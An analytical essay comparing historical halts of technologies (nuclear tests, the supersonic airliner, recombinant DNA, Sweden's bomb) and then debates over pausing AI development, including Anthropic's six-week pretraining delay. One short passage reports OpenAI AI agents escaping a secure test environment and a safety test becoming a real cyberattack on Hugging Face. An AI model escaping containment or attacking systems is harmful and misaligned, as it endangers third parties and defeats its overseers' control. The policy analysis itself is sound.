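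Personalist regimes are worse at completing nuclear weapons projects, but failing to complete a project is not restraint. Jacques Hymans argued in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that rulers who interfere with their scientists damage their own projects. He calculated that all seven countries that began serious weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average, while only three of the ten that began later succeeded, taking about seventeen.

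Concentrated authority could also produce both more programmes and more halts. Suppose a personalist regime has a 15% chance of starting a programme and a 60% chance of later choosing to end one it has started, while for other governments the chances are 5% and 40%. The chance of a deliberate halt is then 9% in a personalist regime and 2% elsewhere. Personalist regimes would have more than four times as many halts per country, so a collection of famous halts would make them look safer. But they would also be twice as likely to end up with a continuing programme (6% compared with 3%).

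The same leader can both pursue a technology and restrain it. Gaddafi had few people to persuade, so he was able to start Libya's nuclear programme and then to give it up quickly once he decided to in December 2003.

### Does the leader's past matter?

If few people can check a leader, the leader's own character should matter more. Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz looked for such an effect in *When Leaders Matter* (2015). They collected biographical data on national leaders in office between 1945 and 2000, and compared those who had taken part in an armed rebellion against a government with those who had not.

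Leaders who had been rebels were more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that people who have fought a government and won tend to accept large risks, and that they value national independence too much to rely readily on an ally's protection. The difference remained when they controlled for other features of the country, and they also tried to rule out the possibility that countries likely to seek the bomb are more likely to choose rebels as leaders.

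Mandela is an exception. He had helped found the ANC's armed wing, yet he kept South Africa free of nuclear weapons. One exception does not refute a difference in averages, but it shows how little anyone can predict about an individual leader from such a difference.

If leaders differ as much as the study suggests, giving one person more power makes the outcome depend more on who that person is. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found something similar for economic growth in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They looked at 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, which made the timing of the change in leadership close to random. Growth shifted noticeably after the deaths of autocrats, for better or worse, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders.

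### Too few countries have faced the choice

Other researchers have questioned how much the nuclear statistics can show. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that scholars disagree about when nuclear programmes began, and even about which activities count as a programme. Mark Bell retested many of the proposed causes in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016). He used three techniques, including one that fits a model to part of the data and checks how well it predicts the rest. The existing explanations performed rather poorly, which suggests that some of them fit past cases but do not generalise well.

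How scholars date and label a few programmes can matter a great deal. Suppose a study covers 40 personalist regimes, of which 6 pursued nuclear weapons, and 160 other governments, of which 9 did. The rates are 15 per cent and just under 6 per cent. If a second scholar decides that two of the six programmes began before the ruler had gained personal control, and moves them to the other group, the rates become roughly 10 per cent and 7 per cent, and most of the difference disappears.

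It is also hard to know which governments had a choice. Many countries never had the money or the engineers to build a bomb, so their failure to build one is not evidence of restraint. In the original example, suppose only 30 of the personalist regimes and 45 of the others could have tried. Then 20 per cent of the capable regimes in each group tried, and the type of regime made no difference. If personalist regimes were mostly poor and only 10 could have tried, the gap would be much wider than it first appeared. Researchers adjust for wealth and industry to reduce this problem, but they cannot observe how close a government came to a decision.

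Evidence about giving up finished weapons is scarcer still. Ten countries have built their own nuclear weapons, and only South Africa has dismantled them all. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Even if the ten are treated as a random sample, one case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. It is also too little evidence to compare types of government.

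Secret programmes are a more worrying source of error in these counts. A list compiled in 1975 of countries that had given up biological weapons would have included the Soviet Union, which had just ratified the treaty banning them but secretly continued its programme. Such lists probably overstate the restraint of closed governments, which can hide programmes more easily than open ones.

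## Which technologies were stopped without a leader's order?

Four cases test the claim that restraint needs concentrated authority. Congress voted to end the American supersonic airliner project in 1971 and to suspend nuclear tests in 1992, both times against the president's wishes. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme after more than ten years of argument, without any leader simply ordering it to stop.

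### The 1992 moratorium on nuclear tests

In October 1991, Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush did not join it, but a year later Congress forced him to stop American tests.

The House of Representatives voted to restrict nuclear testing in 1986, 1987 and 1988, but the Senate did not agree. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) describes the campaign behind those votes. Supporters collected more than a million signatures in three months, and thousands took part in civil disobedience at the Nevada test site. Cortright led one of the campaigning groups in the 1980s, so he may give too much credit to protest, which had failed for years to persuade the Senate.

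The new Soviet halt to nuclear testing helped, particularly after Boris Yeltsin took over the Soviet arsenal, continued the halt and called on the United States to join. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes the bipartisan bill that followed as a response to the halt. So Congress acted without its own president, but in response to an order from another country's leader.

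Summaries of the law disagree about how long it stopped testing, probably because the bill changed on its way through Congress. In June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt, according to the League of Conservation Voters, which scores legislators' votes. The Senate version, from Republican Mark Hatfield and Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell, shortened the halt to nine months but added limits on later tests. Exon had a reputation as a hawk, and Cortright says the sponsors recruited him to broaden their support.

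The final text, in *Public Law 102-377* (U.S. Congress, 1992), set different rules for three periods:

- From October 1992 to the end of June 1993, the United States could not test at all.
- From July 1993 to September 1996, it could carry out up to 15 tests, mostly of warheads with new safety features. The president had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days before testing.
- After 30 September 1996, it could not test unless another country did so after that date, in which case the prohibition would end.

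Cortright gives the Senate vote as 68 to 26, while *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (The Reagan Vision) gives it as 55 to 40. Both may be right, because the Senate dealt with the bill in August and again in September. Only the 68 to 26 margin would have been enough to override a veto.

Bush attacked the measure and threatened a veto. But its sponsors had put it in a large spending bill that included money for Texas, his home state, and a president cannot veto only part of a bill. He reluctantly signed the bill on 2 October, a month before an election. Members of Congress often protect weapons programmes by including them in bills that presidents need, and this time they used the same method to protect a halt.

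### Fifteen tests that never took place

The law guaranteed only nine months without tests. In the spring of 1993, officials asked Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests that the law allowed after that. The Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories would have had six each, and Britain three.

O'Leary had no background in nuclear weapons and, to her staff's astonishment, asked to hear the arguments first. She invited von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, to a meeting with the laboratory directors. The two men doubted that the tests met the law's conditions. The law allowed safety tests only of specific new features, and the Navy had already rejected the only one the laboratories proposed for its missile warheads. Von Hippel recalls that the director of Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, then said in effect that the laboratories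 could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing.

O'Leary concluded that the tests were unnecessary. Von Hippel heard that the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all disagreed but Clinton sided with her. On 3 July Clinton announced that the halt would continue. He extended it twice more, even though China tested that October. In September 1996 he signed an international treaty banning all nuclear tests. The laboratories got their money, and when von Hippel joined the White House staff in 1993, he found an official enforcing a minimum budget of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme.

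Congress started the halt in nuclear testing, but it lasted because President Clinton overruled his most senior security officials. If he had approved the 15 tests, Congress could hardly have stopped them, since he could have vetoed a resolution to block them. The law still made his decision easier, because it put the burden on the laboratories to justify each test, and its 1996 deadline meant they could no longer expect to test indefinitely.

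The outright legal ban on US nuclear tests that began in 1996 ended under its own terms when India tested in May 1998. Since then, the United States has refrained mainly because successive presidents have chosen not to resume testing. The US halt has now lasted 34 years, far longer than Eisenhower's or Mitterrand's. But Russia has gone slightly longer without a test under halts that its leaders ordered, so the length of the US halt is not evidence that halts imposed by a legislature last longer.

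### The supersonic airliner

In the 1960s the American government began paying Boeing to develop a 300-seat airliner that would fly at 1,800 miles an hour. *Advice and Dissent*, a book by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, lists the aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force as early supporters. They thought supersonic travel was the inevitable next step in aviation, and feared that the Soviet Union or Britain and France would dominate the market. In his thesis *Congress and the Supersonic Transport, 1960-1971*, Bell writes that supporters had promoted the programme as necessary and inevitable for more than a decade before Congress ended it.

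Nixon inherited the programme and continued it in 1969, although most members of his own review committee had doubts. Opponents objected to the cost and the noise, especially the sonic boom. Some scientists warned of damage to the upper atmosphere.

In late 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to end funding for the airliner, but the House wanted to keep it, and the dispute held up the whole transport budget. Congress then passed a temporary measure that continued the funding until the end of March, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). The Senate could not yet stop the airliner alone because its funding was part of a budget the government needed.

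The new House voted 215 to 204 against further funds for the supersonic project in a roll call on 18 March 1971 (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. supersonic project set-back*). The House had recently changed its rules to allow members' votes on amendments to be recorded by name, which made supporting an unpopular project riskier for them.

Nixon worked hard to save the supersonic airliner in the Senate. NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance* reported that he was telephoning wavering senators on 24 March, the day of the vote. That morning he also met Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia, an opponent of the project. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* (2008) shows that they discussed American prestige and competition with France and the Soviet Union. The Senate rejected the funding by 51 to 46, and Nixon signed a budget measure without it on 30 March. The government had spent about $864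 million on the project over seven years.

In May the House reversed itself and approved funds for the supersonic transport. In *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon congratulated its members and repeated a promise not to begin production until the environmental concerns were resolved. But the Senate again voted against the project, 58 to 37 (The Press, *S.S.T. Vote*, 1971).

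The president, the manufacturer and much of the government's aviation bureaucracy wanted the airliner, and they had time to organise its defence. Two narrow majorities were still enough to stop the programme, because it could not continue without new money.

The vote ended only the public funding. A private company could still have built a supersonic airliner, and in 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound. But no American airliner has yet carried passengers at that speed.

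### The biologists' moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in animals into bacteria related to those in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

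In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter on behalf of a National Academy of Sciences committee, asking biologists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The committee could not punish anyone who refused, but Berg later wrote that laboratories everywhere had complied.

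About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now thought the restrictions were a mistake, but only a few participants opposed the final statement. The National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

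The moratorium was easier to follow than most. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and several of their leaders had signed the letter. Anyone who ignored the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results without colleagues noticing. The scientists also expected to resume fairly soon, and many hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from doing it.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. The request held up the work for about seven months. A panel of residents heard evidence from both sides and recommended letting the experiments proceed with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977.

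Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up Biopreparat to apply the same techniques to weapons. The moratorium depended on scientists wanting to be seen following it, so it could do little to restrain secret military laboratories.

### Sweden's bomb

Sweden belonged to neither Cold War alliance, and its military feared a Soviet attack. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons soon after Hiroshima, and in 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Sweden to acquire them.

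The governing Social Democrats were divided. Prime Minister Tage Erlander was at first inclined to build the bomb, while the foreign minister, Östen Undén, firmly opposed it. The party's women's federation came out against the bomb in 1956, and two years later campaigners founded an action group to oppose it. Many conservatives supported Swedlund.

Erlander postponed the decision to keep the party together. In 1958 his government refused to pay for designing a weapon but allowed research on protecting Sweden from nuclear attack. Scientists could learn a good deal about building a bomb by studying how to protect people from one, so this compromise kept the option open. A party committee supported further delay the following year.

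The delay helped the opponents. In 1957, polls found that slightly more Swedes supported the bomb than opposed it, but by the mid-1960s a large majority opposed it. Military officers became less enthusiastic as they realised that nuclear weapons would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Some expected the United States to help Sweden in a war anyway. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the remaining research in the early 1970s.

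Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI activism*, estimates that protests raised the chance of this outcome by between 1 and 15 percentage points, though he spent only a few hours on each case and admits that he did not study Sweden in detail. Based on that range, protest seems to have been a minor cause. He gives more weight to opinion within the governing party, which he thinks would have broken apart if it had gone ahead.

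Sweden fits the theory that giving many actors a veto protects the status quo. It had no bomb, so it remained without one for as long as the disagreement lasted. If it had already had a small arsenal in 1958, the same divided party might have kept the weapons for just as long. Erlander's change of mind also mattered, and a prime minister determined to build the bomb might have forced a decision while opinion was still evenly split. But Erlander had to persuade his party, and he never had as much authority over the question as de Klerk had in South Africa.

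### How researchers look for other cases

Matthijs Maas has been compiling a much longer list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or chose not to pursue. In comments on an online forum, Maas said the list had about 160 candidate cases, many of them needing much more investigation. He rated each one on how strong the restraint was and how well the case might apply to advanced AI, and he called these ratings subjective.

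A Verfassungsblog essay describes a wide range of abandoned projects. Edward Teller wanted a bomb with a yield of ten billion tons of TNT, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because they were too risky and expensive. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year effort to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing.

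AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023), which looks for people or organisations that could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it might harm others. This definition would probably exclude Sweden, where many opponents of a small nuclear arsenal feared that it would draw their own country into a war. The researchers find possible cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then investigate the promising ones.

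Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases for the project:

- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could reduce global warming. *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has blocked much of the research.
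- **Nuclear power.** Several countries have banned it or made it very expensive. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl accident, and again in 2011, when their government was planning new reactors.
- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Researchers could test some vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, but ethics boards rarely approve it.

In most of these cases, no leader had to order a halt because the work could not start without permission, funding or public acceptance. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts) adds that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. Regulators with that incentive will often refuse approval, even when many people would benefit.

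Public opposition can halt small experiments. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test equipment for a geoengineering experiment in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents a local indigenous people, objected, and the university's advisory committee put the test on hold. Harrison thinks public pressure was probably the main reason. But opposition to geoengineering research may be weakening, since a British government agency agreed in 2025 to fund small outdoor experiments.

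Maas and Heninger both looked only for cases of restraint, so their lists cannot show how common restraint is. The lists can still be evidence against the claim that restraint requires a leader's order, but only if the cases really involve restraint.

### Were these technologies worth having?

Critics reply that people mostly gave up things they did not want much. Maas's essay attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century partly to drivers who saw petrol cars as more masculine. But petrol cars could also travel much further, because the batteries of the time stored little energy. If buyers chose petrol cars for their range, the decline of electric cars was not a case of restraint.

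The same objection applies to the supersonic airliner, because Congress may simply have stopped a bad investment. *Advice and Dissent* reports that the Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates the government had used, found "no economic justification" for the programme. The manufacturers competing for the contract could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large ordinary jets. Britain and France built Concorde, which flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 but never recovered its development costs.

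That makes the airliner a poor example of people giving up something valuable, but it is still a good test of who can stop a programme. Nixon wanted the airliner enough to lobby individual senators, and many governments have kept funding unprofitable prestige projects.

AI Impacts has a similar worry about Heninger's cases. The benefits of geoengineering or faster vaccines would be enormous but spread across the public. It is unclear how much any one company or government could have gained, so the temptation to pursue them may have been much weaker than the total benefits suggest.

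Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that societies can restrain a technology easily only when a substitute works nearly as well. For example, a country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because they have no real substitute, and many countries built them. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that nobody can stop AI.

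This argument assumes that nuclear weapons are irreplaceable. Sweden is an awkward case for it, because the country could probably have built them but did not. One possible reply is that Swedish officers expected American help, which was a partial substitute. But if a friendly country's promises can adequately replace a weapon, that weapon is not quite irreplaceable. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons also ended up without them.

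Recombinant DNA is the clearest example of a valuable technology that was stopped without a leader's order. It soon became the basis of the biotechnology industry, and by 1982 patients were using human insulin made by altered bacteria. But biologists deferred most of the experiments in question for only about seven months. If the halt had threatened to last for years, companies and ambitious researchers would have had much more reason to break it.

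### Slow, unimportant or dependent on a leader?

Someone who believes restraint needs concentrated authority might also argue that these halts took too long, that the technologies had little military value, or that an executive still had to carry out the halts.

| Halt | Time taken | What the country or profession gave up | What the executive did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Six years from the first House vote | Tests that the Pentagon and the laboratories wanted | Bush signed the law reluctantly, and Clinton extended the halt |
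| Supersonic airliner | About four months from the Senate's vote in late 1970 | A prestige project with doubtful profits | Nixon fought the decision but accepted it |
| Recombinant DNA | Ten months from the first published warning | Several months of promising research | Officials wrote rules after the scientists had stopped |
| Sweden's bomb | Fourteen years from Swedlund's request | A small nuclear arsenal | The cabinet refused funds for a weapon and signed a treaty |

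The complaint that restraint is slow without a leader's order is fair for nuclear testing and Sweden. But the biologists took only about three months longer than Nixon's administration took to get from Laird's request for a review to renouncing biological weapons. The delay did no harm in Sweden, which had no bomb in the meantime, but the United States kept testing while Congress argued.

Limited military value weakens the airliner and recombinant DNA as examples, but it matters much less for the other two cases. The Joint Chiefs still wanted nuclear tests in 1993, although the end of the Cold War had made new warheads less urgent. If a case counted only when the military wanted to keep the technology, Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons would hardly count, because the Joint Chiefs had given them up with little resistance.

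The objection about executives is partly trivial. Whenever a legislature ends a programme, officials have to stop signing contracts, and Nixon's officials did so against his wishes. If obeying a law counts as exercising concentrated authority, then every government has such authority, and it cannot explain restraint. The objection is much stronger for nuclear testing, where Clinton could have ended the halt but chose to extend it.

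The airliner is a counterexample to the claim that only a leader can stop a technology, and Sweden is strong evidence against it too. The biologists' moratorium shows that a profession can agree to stop for a short time. The testing moratorium is a mixed case, because Congress imposed it and a president made it last.

These cases still support the narrower claim that none of the legislatures or professions involved quickly stopped a weapon that their country's armed forces badly wanted while a rival was racing to build it. Eisenhower came closer when he suspended nuclear testing in 1958, but his rival, the Soviet Union, was also ready to stop.

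## Does a pause in AI development need a single authority?

Several companies are racing to build more capable AI, and legislatures and professions have their weakest record of stopping technologies in such races. Some people conclude that only a developer with no close rival would be able to pause. Such a developer could emerge if one company got far enough ahead to stop alone, or if a government merged the competing companies into one project.

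### Spending a lead on safety

In a "surgical pause", a company that is ahead would stop development just before AI becomes dangerous. *Pause For Thought* explains why supporters of this plan want to wait until then. The pause is meant to give time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and researchers learn more when they have advanced models to experiment on. If the pause came early, computer chips would keep improving while it lasted, so companies could train much more powerful models as soon as it ended, and progress would come in one jump. People in the field call this a compute overhang.

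A leading company can pause and use up its lead without anyone's consent, but it needs to know how close it is to dangerous AI and how far behind its nearest rival is. It may know neither, so supporters suggest being cautious about both. By 2023, OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised to pause when the time came, although Alexander found some of these promises more believable than others.

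The lead also has to be long enough to be useful. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, thinks the leading US developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead their Chinese competitors by more than six to 12 months (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time to use. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If so, neither Anthropic's lead nor the American lead over China is nearly long enough.

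The best argument for a single project is that it would allow a longer pause. Suppose a company's nearest American rival is one month behind and its nearest Chinese rival is nine months behind. The company can pause alone for only one month before a rival catches up, but all the American developers could pause together for nine. Merging them into one project would make this possible, but so would a law that bound every American developer.

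### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case for merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single Western project would have no domestic rivals to race, but Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still compete, and governments could use regulation to slow a race between separate companies. Competition also gives companies some reason to publish safety research and look for faults in each other's systems.

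The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could lengthen the West's lead and let it slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive.

Even a longer lead might not produce a pause. Forethought argues that slowing the project down at the crucial time could become politically harder if a government creates it to beat China. The wartime atomic bomb project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but Joseph Rotblat was almost the only one to leave when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not close to having one, and work continued after Germany surrendered.

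A merger would therefore put AI development under the control of fewer actors, at least within the West, without guaranteeing that anyone could stop the project. It might even divide authority among more people within the merged project. A company's chief executive can sometimes halt a training run with the agreement of a few colleagues, whereas a national project would have ministries, contractors and members of Congress with reasons to defend it.

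Forethought's main objection is that one project would have too much power. It would have no rival companies with the expertise to expose misconduct, and its close ties to the government would make it easier for a small group to seize control. Designers could add checks, but a later leader could drop them, whereas nobody inside a project can remove the constraint of outside competition. Forethought thinks centralising is probably harmful overall, but it holds this view with little confidence.

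### Pausing without a central authority

Many people who want to slow AI development do not want one body in charge of it. In the 2023 debate that *Pause For Thought* describes, David Manheim proposed national regulators that would approve small models quickly and watch the most advanced ones closely. He also supported treaties, and cited the bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, replied that most such treaties fail and that a successful one would need some degree of global tyranny. Manheim answered that most treaties do some good and that none had yet led to tyranny.

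Alexander sided with Manheim on this point. He thought governments were much more likely to refuse to sign a treaty or to sign one that didn't work than to create a world dictatorship. Another participant, Quintin Pope, saw concentration of power as the biggest threat from AI and opposed any regulation that would reserve the technology for a few supposedly safer companies.

The argument resumed in late 2026, when Alexander criticised campaigners who wanted AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). He still preferred a mutual pause that included governments. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his second choice, which was for the companies most concerned about alignment to work out a pause among themselves. If both failed, he wanted to keep open a "plan C", in which those companies get as far ahead as they can and then use their lead to work on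 safety.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) that plan C has the same effect as openly trying to dominate the world's AI. In both plans, he argues, a group that considers itself good races to build the dangerous thing before anyone else does. The surgical pause is open to this criticism because a company must build up a lead before it can use it. If several companies try to do so, the plan speeds up the race it is supposed to make safer.

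Some opponents of a pause fear that nobody would ever lift it. Matthew Barnett pointed out in 2023 that some temporary moratoria had become permanent. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of an extremely long halt is low, because people are unlikely to forget a technology that could be so useful. Several halts ordered by single leaders ended within a few years, which gives her view some support.

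### Why don't the leaders simply agree?

Grace, an AI researcher, also asked in 2026 why the people in charge could not just arrange a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei have all said that AI could be a grave danger to humanity. They are rich, capable and used to getting difficult things done. They would need China's leader to agree too, but Grace wondered whether anyone had seriously tried to persuade him.

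Her question is a useful test of the argument for concentrated authority, because if a handful of executives could stop AI by agreeing to, authority is already quite concentrated. But these executives may have less power than it appears. Investors and employees expect progress, and an executive who stopped making it might lose the job, the funding or the staff. Each may also believe that AI would be safer under their own control than under a rival's, and so may prefer to try to win the race rather than end it.

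Each chief executive can slow down their own company, but competing companies that agree to hold back a product may break competition law. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver so that AI companies can coordinate.

The leading developers would also have to agree on what to slow down. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took OpenAI's employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and calls it doubtful that the leading developers would all easily settle on one. A limit on AI development is harder to define than a ban on nuclear tests, because a nuclear test is a fairly clear event, while AI development involves many kinds of work. A limit on one kind would hold some companies back much more than others.

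### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his two main reasons, which were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

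The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company had already used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that it also moved over 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

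Amodei announced a second restriction, which he called an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The restriction is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei thinks the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

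It is unclear whether the delay was a top-down executive decision. Amodei wrote "We recently decided", which could mean that he gave an order, that senior staff agreed or that the board voted. In the passage, he does not say whether anyone objected. If he overruled colleagues who wanted to start on time, the delay resembles Eisenhower's extension of the testing moratorium in 1959. If everybody agreed, it is closer to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, and a committee would have made the same decision.

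Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its initial public offering raised a record $81 billion, ABC News reports. A one-day rise can have many causes, but this one suggests that the six-week delay did not greatly alarm investors. The Straits Times interpreted the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of investor pressure.

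OpenAI had paused some of its training earlier in the year, but in response to accidents. In July one of its safety tests turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August the company paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The pause applied to its latest models and lasted two weeks, though its largest planned run remained on hold (Liu, 2026, *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, Yicai). OpenAI improved its security, but in September its AI agents again escaped from a supposedly secure test environment, and it paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

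### How much time does it buy?

The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The delay affects one large training run, and Anthropic's other research and development can continue.

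The 14-day rule would do more if Anthropic kept it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement. Lifland expects it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

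Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gets a larger number from a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models remain before a point of no return, waiting 14 days for each adds up to 84 days. He generously assumes no progress during each wait, although researchers can keep working with the previous model. He still considers 84 days hopelessly inadequate, and criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do.

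These estimates measure only lost time. The delay may also make the next model safer, which was its stated purpose, and may encourage other companies to do something similar.

### Should one company stop first?

Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to stop, whatever competitors do. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with a rough calculation. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60 per cent chance if another company does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance of a good outcome would then fall.

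Whether stopping improves the chance of a good outcome depends on how others react. Suppose that chance is 95 per cent with a general pause, 80 per cent if Anthropic wins the race, and 60 per cent if another developer wins. Stopping for good is then better for Anthropic only if the chance that the others will follow exceeds 57 per cent, since 0.57 × 0.95 + 0.43 × 0.60 is about 0.80. Dearnaley's comparison assumes that Anthropic would otherwise win the race. If it has only an even chance of winning, carrying on gives a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome, and stopping is better once the chance of others following exceeds 29 per cent.

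A company can improve the odds by making its pause conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everyone. If a failed attempt lowered the chance of a good outcome only from 80 to 78 per cent, Anthropic would need a 12 per cent chance of being followed to justify pausing. But, as Irving admits, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others had responded.

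Lifland would apply a similar idea between countries. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed set on racing regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

There are small signs of companies matching each other. After Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, Constantin reports. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. But OpenAI also said in a blog post that it was imperative to continue building smarter AI (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Letting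 in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a training run, so this exchange is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would match a long pause.

### Amodei's case for laws instead of a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

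Amodei wants the law to slow developers down. His proposed legislation would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait before using new models for AI research. The government could block the training or release of a model whose safety and security had not kept pace with its capabilities. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

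Such a law would give American companies much of what supporters of a single project hope for. A company that slowed down would not fall behind its domestic rivals, because they would have to slow down too. The companies would stay separate and could still expose each other's failures.

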